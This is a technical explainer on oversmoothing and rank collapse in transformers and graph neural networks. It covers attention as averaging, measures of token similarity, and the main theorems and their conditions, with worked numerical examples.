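# Oversmoothing in Transformers: What Repeated Attention Mixing Does to Token Representations

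## Attention as averaging over a graph of tokens

Oversmoothing is the tendency of vectors in a deep neural network to grow more alike as they pass through layers that average them with one another. The term comes from research on graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules or citation records by repeatedly averaging each item with its neighbours. Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, trace the word to a 2018 paper by Li and colleagues on such networks, and the first report of a similar effect in transformers to 2021. Averaging is also a good part of what transformers, the networks behind current language models, do. Whether it gradually removes the differences between words depends on how a transformer layer works.

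### Inside a transformer layer

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models whose weights anyone can download. The larger one has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, a vector of 2,880 numbers for each position in the text, and 36 layers that update those vectors in turn.

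The running vector at a position is called the residual stream. Each layer adds its output to this vector rather than overwriting it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers, and that what one layer writes persists unless a later layer cancels it.

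A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP, and only attention moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that run in parallel, 64 per layer in gpt-oss-120b. From each token's vector a head computes a query, a key and a value, three shorter vectors, by multiplying with three learned matrices. The dot product of token i's query with token j's key, divided by the square root of their common length m, is a score for that pair. A function called softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each by the total for token i:

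Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √m) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ / √m)

For each token i, the weights Aᵢⱼ are positive and sum to one over j. The head averages the value vectors with these weights, an output matrix converts the average back to full width, and the layer adds the result to token i's stream. Models that generate text one token at a time also need a causal mask, which sets the score of every later position to minus infinity so that its weight is zero. Each token can then draw only on its own position and the ones before it, which leaves the first token with nothing but itself to attend to.

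The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one token at a time. It expands the token's vector, typically to four times its width, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back down. Most of a model's parameters are in its MLPs. In gpt-oss-120b, MLPs account for about 115 billion of the 117 billion parameters, and attention accounts for less than one billion.

Layer normalization keeps the vectors at a workable scale. It subtracts from each vector the average of that vector's own entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. This average is different from the average token discussed below, which is taken across tokens. The gpt-oss models use a variant that divides by the root mean square before each attention and MLP block. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Self-Attention to Connection Laplacian* that, within a layer, a small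 change to one token's vector alters only that token's output from the normalization and the MLP, so only attention mixes tokens.

### The update in one line

Stack the n token vectors as the rows of a matrix X, and write A for the n × n table of attention weights. For one head together with the residual connection, the update is

X′ = X + A X W

where W is the product of the value matrix and the output matrix. Multiplying by A on the left combines rows, that is, tokens. Multiplying by W on the right combines the coordinates inside each vector and does the same to every token. Elhage and colleagues stress how cleanly the two come apart: the choice of tokens to draw on is separate from the choice of what to read from them and how to write it. With several heads the layer adds up one term A X W per head, each with its own A and its own W.

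Dovonon and colleagues leave normalization and the MLP out of the formula because including them would make an exact analysis of the eigenvalues intractable. They also hold A and W fixed from layer to layer. Despite these large simplifications, they report that the formula accounts for the smoothing behaviour of the full vision transformers they examined.

As a toy example of this averaging, suppose two tokens hold the numbers 10 and 20, and each new value is 0.7 of the token's own number plus 0.3 of the other's. The new values are 13 and 17, so the gap shrinks from 10 to 4. A second round would shrink it to 1.6. If both tokens had started at 15, they would have stayed there.

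The last observation holds for any attention matrix whose rows sum to one. If every token has the same vector c, the average for token i is

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ c = c Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ = c

The constant signal is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue 1. This holds for every text and every ordinary softmax head, with or without a causal mask, because the weights in each row sum to 1 however they are distributed. If all tokens share the same vector c, the matrix W maps it to cW at every position, and the residual connection gives c + cW. Normalization and the MLP also return equal outputs for equal inputs, so the tokens would remain identical through all the remaining layers.

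The gpt-oss models are a partial exception. Each attention head has a learned extra term in the softmax denominator, so the weights on the tokens sum to less than one and the head can attend to no token. Given identical vectors, such a head can return different outputs, but they are all multiples of one vector.

### Message passing beside attention

A graph is a set of nodes with edges joining some pairs of them, such as atoms joined by bonds or papers joined by citations. In a message-passing graph neural network, every node has a vector, which each layer updates in three steps. The layer computes a message for each of the node's neighbours, combines the messages with an operation that ignores their order, such as a sum or a mean, and computes the node's new vector from the old one and the combined message. *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (Joshi, 2025) sets out these steps in general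 form. One layer carries information across one edge, so L layers carry it across L edges.

The graph convolutional network is a widely used case. Arroyo, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Over-smoothing and Over-squashing*, give its update as

H′ = f(Â H W)

Here the rows of H are the node vectors, f is a simple nonlinear function, and Â is the table of connections, with each node also joined to itself and every entry rescaled by the number of connections at its two ends. The product Â H W has the same form as A X W, with tokens in place of nodes and attention weights in place of edge weights. In both cases, a mixing matrix blends the vectors and a second matrix applies the same transformation to each of them. Joshi concludes that a transformer is a graph neural network on a complete graph, where every token is a neighbour of every other. The most similar graph neural network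 is the graph attention network, which also computes its weights with a softmax, but only between nodes that the given graph connects.

Arroyo and colleagues infer that the two families should share the same pitfalls. The algebra makes it reasonable to look for shared pitfalls but does not prove they exist, because the mixing matrices differ in ways that directly affect smoothing.

In a graph convolutional network, Â comes with the data and is the same in every layer, so the long-run effect of applying it repeatedly is comparatively easy to work out. A transformer computes A afresh in each layer from the current vectors. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, calls this a soft topology, since the strength of each connection depends on the input. For example, gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers of 64 heads, which produce 2,304 attention matrices that change with the text.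 Its permitted edges also vary with depth, because layers that can attend to the whole context, up to 131,072 tokens, alternate with layers limited to a 128-token window. Some heads may average broadly, while others put nearly all their weight on a single token and mix very little. However, Lee notes that softmax never returns exactly zero, so every permitted edge keeps some positive weight.

Attention also differs from the standard theory in direction. The graphs in that theory are mostly undirected, so influence runs both ways along an edge. Under a causal mask, later tokens receive information from earlier ones but not the reverse. Lin and colleagues observe that, even without a mask, the weight from i to j need not equal the weight from j to i. Mixing with Â also preserves a slightly different signal than attention does. The rows of Â do not generally sum to one, and Â leaves unchanged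 a signal proportional to the square root of each node's number of connections, including its connection to itself.

A graph convolution applies one transformation, W, to the messages on all edges. Lin and colleagues prove that an attention layer with H heads is equivalent, up to a factor of H, to a single averaging step that uses the mean of the heads' attention matrices and gives each pair of tokens its own transformation. Two neighbours' vectors can therefore be transformed differently before they reach a token, and the result need not resemble a blend of the originals. W can also reverse signs. With W = −1 in the toy case above, the update subtracts the averages 13 and 17 from 10 and 20, leaving −3 and 3. This removes most of what the tokens had in common but keeps a difference between them.

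### Measures of sameness

Researchers have defined vectors becoming alike in several ways, and a network can meet one definition but not another. Dovonon and colleagues order three of these definitions from strictest to loosest.

The strictest is distance from the mean token. Let M be the matrix in which every row is the average of all token vectors. The measure is the size of X − M divided by the size of M, and it reaches zero only if all tokens become identical relative to their mean. (The graph literature more often uses Dirichlet energy, which adds up squared differences across edges.)

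The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The cosine similarity of a whole text is the average over all pairs of tokens. This measure compares only directions, so the vectors (1, 0) and (2, 0) have the maximum similarity of 1 although they are not equal.

Exact rank, the loosest of these notions, is the number of independent directions that the vectors span. Identical nonzero tokens always have rank 1, but very different tokens can too, such as (1, 0) and (−1, 0), whose cosine similarity is −1. A tiny perturbation can also change exact rank, as Ipsen and Saibaba (2024) emphasise in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, so in practice one must choose a threshold below which a direction no longer counts.

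Two continuous substitutes avoid the threshold. Both start from the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … of X, which measure how far the matrix extends along a set of perpendicular directions, largest first. In 2007 Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed dividing each singular value by the sum of them all, which gives shares pₖ, and taking the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

effective rank = exp(−Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ)

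The value lies between 1 and the exact rank, and equals the exact rank only when all nonzero singular values are the same. Stable rank uses squares:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

The stable rank has the same bounds as the effective rank. *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) describes it as a measure of how collinear the rows and columns of a matrix are. It uses squared singular values, so weak directions count for much less. For singular values 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, the exact rank grows with every term, the effective rank approaches 4, and the stable rank never exceeds 4/3. Ipsen and Saibaba mention that some authors also call the stable rank "effective rank", so figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same formula.

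### Two vectors that look the same

Two tokens with the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a dot product of 99 and a squared length of 101 each, so their cosine similarity is 99/101, or 0.98. The matrix with these vectors as rows has perpendicular columns, (10, 10) and (1, −1), so its singular values are the columns' lengths, 14.14 and 1.41. Their shares of the total are 10/11 and 1/11, which gives an effective rank of about 1.36. The stable rank is (200 + 2)/200 = 1.01. The exact rank is still 2, and the sign of the second coordinate tells the tokens apart without error, even though they have nearly merged by the other three measures.

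Subtracting the mean token, (10, 0), from the tokens (10, 1) and (10, −1) leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. Dividing the first coordinate of each token by ten instead gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular.

| Measure | Original vectors | Mean token subtracted | First coordinate divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the mean token | 0.1 | undefined (the mean is zero) | 1 |
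| Cosine similarity | 0.98 | −1 | 0 |
| Exact rank | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Effective rank | 1.36 | 1 | 2 |
| Stable rank | 1.01 | 1 | 2 |

In the last column, dividing by ten raises the stable rank from almost its minimum to its maximum, even though division by ten is reversible and so can neither create nor destroy information. Ipsen and Saibaba show that multiplying by an invertible matrix can push stable rank to either extreme, and not only for small matrices. In the middle column, both continuous ranks are at their minimum even though the two vectors differ in direction almost as much as possible.

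A high effective rank also does not guarantee that a network's vectors are useful. *Are We Measuring Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks Correctly?* (2025) argues that effective rank captures oversmoothing more reliably than Dirichlet-type measures. But *Exploring Oversmoothing with Householder Matrices* (2026) reports that one version of HouseGNN, a 128-layer graph network, fell to very low test accuracy on Cora, a standard set of linked research papers, even though its vectors stayed well apart and its effective rank and Dirichlet energy both stayed high.

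If two tokens have exactly the same vector, no function of that vector can tell them apart. Rounding can make two vectors identical when the difference between them is small enough. Otherwise, a later layer may still be able to magnify the difference, as the division by ten does. So when the vectors in a transformer grow alike, the information that distinguished them may be lost, or it may only be harder to detect.

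## Oversmoothing in graph neural networks

A graph convolutional network uses the same mixing matrix at every layer, so we can calculate the exact effect of repeated averaging by splitting the node values into patterns and tracking each pattern separately.

### Frequencies on a graph

Suppose each node holds one number. The graph Laplacian is the matrix L = D − B, where B has a 1 for every pair of connected nodes and 0 elsewhere, and D has each node's number of connections on its diagonal. For a list of node values x, multiplying out gives

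xᵀ L x = Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)², summed over all edges (i, j)

This sum is the Dirichlet energy. It is zero when connected nodes hold the same value, and it grows as neighbours' values move further apart. If the nodes hold vectors, squared distances replace the squared differences.

L only rescales certain patterns of values, called its eigenvectors. The scaling factor, or eigenvalue, equals the pattern's energy divided by its squared length. For a path of three nodes, the patterns are (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (1, −2, 1), with eigenvalues 0, 1 and 3. Graph researchers call these eigenvalues frequencies, because a constant signal has the lowest and a zigzag the highest. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object to the word because ordinary frequencies depend on shifting a signal along a line or a grid, and a general graph has no such shift. They still agree that graph convolutions favour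 smooth signals, so we can use "frequency" here if it means only the amount of variation across edges.

### Three nodes

Each node on the path replaces its value with the mean of its own value and its neighbours' values. The end nodes average two numbers and the middle node averages three. Starting from (7, 0, 0), the values change as follows.

| Round | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Dirichlet energy |
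|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| 1 | 3.50 | 2.33 | 0 | 6.81 |
| 2 | 2.92 | 1.94 | 1.17 | 1.55 |
| 3 | 2.43 | 2.01 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| Limit | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The averaging matrix has eigenvalues 1, 1/2 and −1/6, with eigenvectors (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (3, −4, 3). The starting values are 2, 3.5 and 0.5 times these patterns, added together, so after t rounds the values are

2 (1, 1, 1) + 3.5 (1/2)ᵗ (1, 0, −1) + 0.5 (−1/6)ᵗ (3, −4, 3)

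The first term never changes. The gap between the two ends halves each round, so it is 7 × (1/2)ᵗ after t rounds, and the zigzag is almost gone after two rounds.

This averaging is a low-pass filter. Dividing each row of L by the number of values that its node averages gives a rescaled Laplacian. If a pattern has frequency μ on this scale, one round of averaging multiplies it by 1 − μ. On the path, the frequencies are 0, 1/2 and 7/6. As long as every node includes itself in its average, all frequencies stay below 2, so on a connected graph every pattern except the constant one shrinks. If the nodes leave themselves out, the filter can fail to smooth the values. On the path, for example, (7, 0, 0) becomes (0, 3.5, 0), then (3.5, 0, 3.5), and keeps alternating between the last two.

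The slowest-shrinking pattern determines the rate of smoothing. Its factor is 1/2, so the spectral gap is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. *Measuring Over-smoothing beyond Dirichlet energy* (2025) derives the same link between the rate of smoothing and the Laplacian's smallest nonzero eigenvalue. In a graph where every node connects to every other, plain averaging has a gap of 1 and makes all nodes equal in a single round. An attention head that spread its weight evenly over all tokens would also make them equal in a single round.

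The matrix Â of a graph convolutional network has the same three eigenvalues on this path but a different limit. Repeatedly multiplying (7, 0, 0) by Â gives a vector that approaches (2, 2.45, 2). These entries are proportional to the square roots of 2, 3 and 2, which are the numbers of values the three nodes combine.

### The theorems and their conditions

In *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning*, Li, Han and Wu (2018) recognised graph convolution as this kind of smoothing and coined the term "oversmoothing". They first showed that some smoothing helps. On the Cora citation data, with 20 labelled papers per class, a network that ignored the citations classified 53% of papers correctly with one layer and 56% with two. Adding the averaging step raised these figures to 71% and 80%. Papers in the same cluster tend to be densely linked, so averaging makes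 their vectors more alike and the classes easier to separate.

They then ran untrained networks with random weights on the social network of a 34-member karate club with two groups. Networks with two layers separated the groups fairly well, but those with three to five layers mixed them. Their theorem generalises the three-node calculation by showing that repeated averaging makes the nodes in each connected part of a graph converge to a common value, or to values proportional to the square root of each node's number of connections. The proof covers only averaging, without weight matrices or nonlinear functions.

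Oono and Suzuki (2019), in *Graph Neural Networks Exponentially Lose Expressive Power for Node Classification*, added both. Let d(X) be the distance from the node vectors X to the nearest arrangement that reveals only which connected part a node is in and how many connections it has. Let λ be the largest eigenvalue of Â in absolute value, leaving out the eigenvalue 1, and let s be the largest singular value of any weight matrix, that is, the most by which a layer's weights can stretch a vector. For networks whose nonlinear function is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, they proved that after l layers

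d(X⁽ˡ⁾) ≤ (sλ)ˡ d(X⁽⁰⁾)

If sλ is below 1, the distance shrinks exponentially. On the three-node path, λ is 1/2, so this happens whenever the weights stretch vectors by less than a factor of two.

The theorem is informative over a much narrower range of s on real citation graphs. On Cora, the threshold 1/λ is about 1.0036, and all the vectors shrink to zero anyway if s is below 1, so the theorem gives a meaningful result only for s between 1 and 1.0036. To test the theorem, Oono and Suzuki added random edges to Cora until the threshold reached 1.11. Networks with s above the threshold were more accurate than those below it in almost every configuration, and training did not reduce s below the threshold. So the theorem does not establish that trained networks on sparse graphs must collapse. Dense graphs are more at risk of collapse because, for large random graphs that are not too sparse,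 the threshold grows without limit as nodes are added.

In *A Note on Over-Smoothing for Graph Neural Networks*, Cai and Wang (2020) give a shorter proof of essentially the same bound. They use a version of Dirichlet energy that first divides each node's vector by the square root of the number of values the node combines. Averaging multiplies this energy by at most λ², the weights multiply it by at most s², and ReLU never increases it. The energy therefore decays exponentially to zero if s²λ² is below 1, the same condition as before. Cai and Wang concede that their assumption on the weights may be too strong. In a footnote they call over-smoothing "a misnomer", because their proof tracks the energy itself, not its ratio to the size of the signal. They leave the relative quantity as an open problem.

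Graph attention networks learn how much weight each neighbour receives, but Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2023) proved in *Demystifying Oversmoothing in Attention-Based Graph Neural Networks* that learned weights alone do not prevent smoothing. They assume that the products of the weight matrices, with each entry replaced by its absolute value, stay bounded however many layers the network has. The node vectors then stay bounded, and so do the attention scores. Softmax turns bounded scores into weights, so every edge keeps a weight of at least some fixed positive number ε. On a connected undirected graph where nodes attend to themselves, the product of these attention matrices approaches a matrix with identical rows as layers are added, even though the matrices differ between layers. All nodes then converge to one vector, at an exponential rate for common nonlinear functions (ReLU needs an extra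 condition).

Wu and colleagues also trained 128-layer networks on six datasets, using attention in some networks and fixed averaging in others. The distance from the mean node representation fell exponentially with depth in both kinds, but more slowly with attention.

### Vanishing gradients

In 2025 and 2026, researchers disputed that these theorems explain why deep graph networks perform badly. Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, the sensitivity of the error to that weight. To compute the gradients for early layers, it passes the error back through all the later layers and multiplies it by each one's matrix of sensitivities. Arroyo and colleagues note, from research on recurrent networks, that if each factor has size λ, the product over k layers is at most λᵏ. If λ is 1/2, at most about 0.00000006 of the signal remains after 24 layers, so the early layers hardly learn.

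*On Vanishing Gradients, Over-Smoothing, and Over-Squashing in GNNs* (2025) applies this account to graph networks. It finds that gradients vanish severely after only a few layers and ties oversmoothing directly to the same mechanism. A redesign borrowed from state-space models, a family of recurrent networks, largely relieved the problem without adding trainable parameters. In *The Oversmoothing Fallacy*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) go further. They argue that earlier studies mistook vanishing gradients for oversmoothing, and they attribute the vanishing to the weight matrices and nonlinear functions rather than the averaging.

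The algebra is consistent with both views. Averaging has eigenvalue 1 on one pattern, so only small weights or the nonlinear function can shrink the part of an error signal that follows that pattern. But averaging does shrink the part of the error that differs from node to node. *Backward Oversmoothing* (2025) shows how this can stall training. Once the forward pass has made all nodes nearly alike, training the last layer removes the average error across nodes. Only errors that differ between nodes remain, and averaging cancels them during the backward pass. The paper proves that the whole network is then close to a stationary point, where gradients are almost zero although better solutions exist. A network could learn weights large enough to resist smoothing, but plain deep graph networks generally do not.

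Park and colleagues report that networks with normalization and skip connections, such as the residual connection, can have many layers without performing worse. If so, deep graph networks performed poorly largely because they lacked components that transformers already include.

Even when smoothing does occur, it need not reduce accuracy. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica (2025), in *Oversmoothing, "Oversquashing", Heterophily, Long-Range, and more*, argue that researchers had turned observations about particular networks into universal rules, and refute such rules with small counterexamples. For example, in a graph made of two disconnected groups, each with its own label, complete smoothing gives every node in a group the same vector. If the two groups' vectors differ, a classifier can still label every node correctly.

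### What Dirichlet energy misses

Suppose each round on the three-node path also multiplies the values by 3. The common value then grows as 2 × 3ᵗ and the gap between the ends grows as 7 × 1.5ᵗ. Dirichlet energy rises without limit, but the gap still halves every round relative to the common value. With a multiplier of 0.1, the energy falls quickly towards zero, mostly because the values themselves shrink. Roth (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Avoiding Limitations of Convolutions on Graphs*, traces several contradictory definitions of oversmoothing to this confusion between vectors becoming alike and vectors becoming small.

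The Dirichlet energy also depends on the choice of Laplacian. Bison and Sperduti (2025), in *Analysis of Dirichlet Energies as Over-smoothing Measures*, point out that the normalized energy can be zero even when the nodes are not identical. For example, the limit (2, 2.45, 2) has an energy of 0 by Cai and Wang's normalized definition but 0.40 by the unnormalized one.

*Are We Measuring Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks Correctly?*, by Zhang and colleagues, supports the objection with a theorem and an experiment. The theorem applies to networks that have no nonlinear functions and whose weight matrices are drawn at random from one distribution. Under mild conditions on that distribution, the part of X outside the dominant pattern becomes negligible relative to the part inside it, whatever the size of the weights. The rate is the ratio of the second-largest eigenvalue of Â to the largest.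 The stable rank of the node vectors therefore tends to 1 even when their Dirichlet energy grows.

Zhang and colleagues trained separate networks at eight depths between 2 and 24 layers, on seven datasets, with and without attention. They correlated each network's accuracy with the logarithm of each measure at its last hidden layer.

| Measure | Average correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Effective rank minus 1 | 0.91 |
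| Stable rank minus 1 | 0.84 |
| Dirichlet energy divided by the squared size of X | 0.40 |
| Average cosine distance between neighbours | 0.16 |
| Dirichlet energy | −0.72 |

The negative figure means energy tended to be higher in the less accurate networks, the opposite of what a measure of smoothing should show. Zhang and colleagues add that most published demonstrations of energy decay used very deep networks that were untrained or trained so badly that their accuracy was far from acceptable. They include Wu and colleagues' 128-layer experiments in this group.

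Rank is the better indicator here, but the correlations do not show that falling rank causes the errors. Accuracy generally fell as depth increased, so any quantity that declines with depth would correlate with it. A network whose early layers never learned could have low rank and low accuracy for that reason alone. The loss of accuracy also varied widely between datasets. On Cora, 24-layer graph convolutional networks kept 27% of the accuracy of two-layer ones, but on a dataset of Amazon ratings they kept 86%.

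### Residual connections and normalization

Scholkemper, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Connections and Normalization Can Provably Prevent Oversmoothing in GNNs*, asked what the standard remedies preserve. They analysed networks without nonlinear functions, mostly with random weights. Their residual connection adds the starting vectors X⁽⁰⁾ back at every layer:

X⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = (1 − α) A X⁽ᵗ⁾ W₁ + α X⁽⁰⁾ W₂

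Here A is the fixed mixing matrix and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the connection. On the three-node path, with α = 1/2 and both weights equal to 1, values that start at (7, 0, 0) settle at about (5.03, 1.08, 0.36) instead of (2, 2, 2).

With high probability, such a network keeps part of its starting signal at every depth. Scholkemper and colleagues also show that, with suitable weights, it can reach exactly the combinations of the columns of X⁽⁰⁾, A X⁽⁰⁾, A² X⁽⁰⁾ and so on. For the starting values (7, 0, 0), these combinations include every possible set of three values. If all three nodes start with the same number, averaging never creates a difference between them, so the residual connection has no difference to restore.

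A transformer's residual connection differs in that it adds back the previous layer's vectors instead of the original ones. Oono and Suzuki compared this kind of connection to a lazy random walk, which sometimes stays where it is but still reaches the same equilibrium. If each node on the path keeps half its current value and takes half from the average, the slowest factor rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the nodes still converge to 2. By this reasoning, such connections only delay smoothing. But Oono and Suzuki also noted that others had trained 56-layer residual graph networks with good results, and concluded that the situation might be more complicated than the analogy suggests.

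Scholkemper and colleagues studied batch normalization, which subtracts each feature's mean across all nodes and rescales the result. The rescaling prevents the node vectors from collapsing to a single direction. They still converge exponentially, but to a space spanned by as many leading eigenvectors as the network has features. Subtracting the mean changes which patterns the mixing preserves and can weaken useful information about the graph. Layer normalization in transformers does not act across tokens, so this result does not apply directly to transformers.

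### Conditions that attention changes

The eigenvalue arguments of Li and colleagues, Oono and Suzuki, and Cai and Wang need a fixed mixing matrix, as do the results of Scholkemper and colleagues. Attention matrices are neither fixed nor symmetric, and the eigenvalues of different asymmetric matrices do not determine how their product behaves. The proof by Wu and colleagues avoids this problem because every matrix whose rows sum to one preserves the constant signal, and ε keeps the weight on every edge away from zero.

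That proof covers infinite depth, however, and the rate it guarantees can be tiny. If all attention scores among n tokens lie between −10 and 10, the smallest possible weight is e⁻²⁰/n. Each round of averaging is then guaranteed to narrow the range of values by only about two parts in a billion, so a hundred layers might change almost nothing. Actual attention weights may mix tokens far faster, but finding out requires measuring them.

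The theorems of Oono and Suzuki, Cai and Wang, and Wu and colleagues all require weights that do not stretch differences between node vectors faster than averaging shrinks them. The rank theorem of Zhang and colleagues drops this condition, so its conclusion is harder to avoid by enlarging the weights, but it assumes a fixed graph and a purely linear network. It also assumes that each layer replaces the old vectors, whereas a transformer layer adds its update to them.

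Roth also finds that a layer with a single mixing matrix amplifies the same patterns in every feature, and proves that only a layer with several different mixing matrices can avoid this. A transformer layer with several attention heads has such matrices, so it can amplify different patterns in different features, although the benefit would be small if the heads attend in nearly the same way.

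## Rank collapse in networks of attention alone

Attention weights depend on the current token vectors, so arguments that assume a fixed matrix don't apply. *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) uses this dependence to prove a result about networks made only of attention layers, without MLPs or residual connections (which the paper calls skip connections). Under certain conditions, the tokens in such a network become identical much faster than they would under repeated averaging with a fixed matrix.

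### Paths through the heads

Without residual connections, a layer with H heads replaces X by the sum of A X W over its heads. Substituting one layer's output into the next multiplies these sums out. After L layers, the result has one term for every way of choosing one head per layer:

X⁽ᴸ⁾ = Σ A_path X W_path, summed over all paths

Here A_path is the product of the attention matrices of the chosen heads, and W_path is the product of their value and output matrices. There are Hᴸ paths, or about 8.9 trillion in a network of 12 layers with 12 heads each.

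A product of matrices whose rows sum to one also has rows that sum to one, so each path takes weighted averages of the original tokens and then applies a single linear transformation to all of them. The bias terms of all layers together add the same vector to every token, so they cannot help distinguish tokens. Unlike W_path, A_path depends on the text. Each attention matrix after the first layer depends on the combined output of all heads in the layer below, so the paths are not independent networks.

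### The bound

To measure how far the tokens are from identical, Dong and colleagues subtract one shared vector x from every row of X, choosing x to make the remainder R as small as possible. They call R the residual, but it is unrelated to residual connections, so "deviation" is a safer name. Its size δ is the square root of the product of R's largest column sum and largest row sum, both taken over absolute values. This size is zero only when all tokens are identical, which is the strict form of rank collapse. Exact rank would not work as a measure because the output has full rank with probability one at any finite depth, as *Lambda-Skip Connections* (Arangath Joseph, Zeilinger and colleagues, 2024) notes.

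For a single layer, the bound is

δ′ ≤ c δ³, with c = 4βH / √m

where m is the length of the query and key vectors. The number β limits the weights: in every head, the size of the combined query-key matrix times the size of W must be at most β. Applying the bound L times gives

δ⁽ᴸ⁾ ≤ c^((3ᴸ − 1)/2) (δ⁽⁰⁾)^(3ᴸ)

The exponent on the initial deviation is 3 after one layer, 9 after two, 27 after three and 531,441 after twelve. Dong and colleagues call this decay doubly exponential because the exponent itself grows exponentially. The number of paths grows only exponentially with depth, too slowly to prevent the collapse.

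### Why the deviation is cubed

We can write token i as x + rᵢ, where x is the shared vector and rᵢ is the token's own deviation from it. Its score for token j is the product of x + rᵢ, the query-key matrix, and x + rⱼ, which expands into four terms. Two of them do not depend on j, so they add the same amount to all of token i's scores and softmax cancels them. The term that combines x with rⱼ depends on j but is the same for every token i. Only the term that combines rᵢ with rⱼ can make one token's attention weights differ from another's.

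That term contains two deviations, so when the tokens' deviations are ten times smaller, the differences between attention rows are about a hundred times smaller. If the rows were exactly equal, every token would receive the same average and the collapse would be complete in one layer. When the rows differ slightly, the averages differ by roughly the difference between rows times the tokens' deviations. This adds a third factor of ten, so the differences between outputs are about a thousand times smaller. The rows of a fixed averaging matrix don't become more similar as the tokens do, so the deviation shrinks by roughly the same factor in each layer.

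Take two tokens, (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), and one head whose scores are plain dot products and whose W leaves vectors unchanged. The first coordinate stays at 1. In the first layer, each token's attention weight is 0.622 on itself and 0.378 on the other, which reduces the second coordinates to 0.122 and −0.122. The tokens are now more similar, so the weights in the next layer are almost equal.

| Layers | Weight on itself | Deviation with attention | Deviation if cubed | Deviation if halved |
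|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.622 | 0.122 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.507 | 0.0018 | 0.0020 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.500002 | 0.000000006 | 0.0000000075 | 0.0625 |

The last column shows the result of using fixed weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Those weights halve the difference between the two tokens at each layer, so a later layer could still easily magnify it. With recomputed attention, the weights in the fourth layer would differ from one half by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. Both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic round that amount away, so the two tokens become exactly identical.

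### Conditions on weights and inputs

Dong and colleagues state that the bound guarantees collapse when 4βH is below √m (that is, c is below 1) and the initial deviation is small. Rearranging the formula shows that the bound guarantees collapse exactly when c times the square of the initial deviation is below 1. Otherwise the bound grows with depth and is uninformative.

This is a severe restriction. For 128 tokens with 768 coordinates each, where every coordinate differs from the shared vector's by 1, the deviation δ is √(128 × 768), or about 314. The bound requires c to be below about 0.00001. With 12 heads and queries of length 64, c is 6β, so the weights would have to be tiny.

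Tokens can also collapse when the bound does not guarantee it. In the two-token example, the guarantee covers only second coordinates below about 0.35, yet the tokens collapse from 0.5. Dong and colleagues call their condition pessimistic because they saw collapse well outside it. But the restriction to small inputs also reflects a real effect, since large inputs can spread the attention scores so far apart that the tokens barely mix. If the same two tokens start at (1, 3) and (1, −3), each gives the other a weight of only 0.000000015, and one layer reduces the deviation by less than a ten-millionth. Large weights in the query-key matrix have the same effect. *Only Large Weights (And Not Skip Connections)* (2025) argues that large weights are what prevents rank collapse.

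The published proof also has gaps, which Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022) describe in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*. One step requires the score differences that remain after the cancellation to be at most 1, and Dong and colleagues confirmed to them that they had left out this assumption. Another step relies on an inequality between matrix norms, and Wang and colleagues give a counterexample with two tokens in which the left side is 4 and the right side is 3. A cruder estimate of that step would add a factor of at most √n to c, where n is the number of tokens. The cubic dependence still holds whenever tokens are similar enough, since it follows from the expansion of the scores, but the constant 4 is in doubt. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) restates the theorem with 8 in place of 4.

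### Experiments with the connections removed

Dong and colleagues tested the prediction on BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, three language models from 2018 and 2019. They ran each model, before and after training, on 32 excerpts of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies and recorded the deviation relative to the size of the token vectors at the end of every layer. All three models collapsed rapidly once the residual connections were removed, and keeping the MLPs did not seem to help.

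They warn against reading much into the result for MLPs, because removing the residual connections gives a trained MLP very different inputs from those it was trained on. They expected slower collapse in a network retrained without these connections. The same objection applies to the attention layers, whose weights were also trained on vectors that included everything the residual stream had carried forward.

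A smaller experiment by Dong and colleagues avoids this problem. They trained a single layer to move two points along opposite arcs of a circle, always giving it the correct current positions, until its error was close to zero. They then fed the layer its own predictions repeatedly, which amounts to a deep network with the same weights in every layer and no residual connections between layers. Without an MLP or a residual connection inside the layer, the two points converged. The convergence was clear at a width of 32 and hardly visible at 128, which they attribute to the larger β of wider layers. Adding either an MLP or a residual connection inside the layer stopped the convergence or slowed it drastically.

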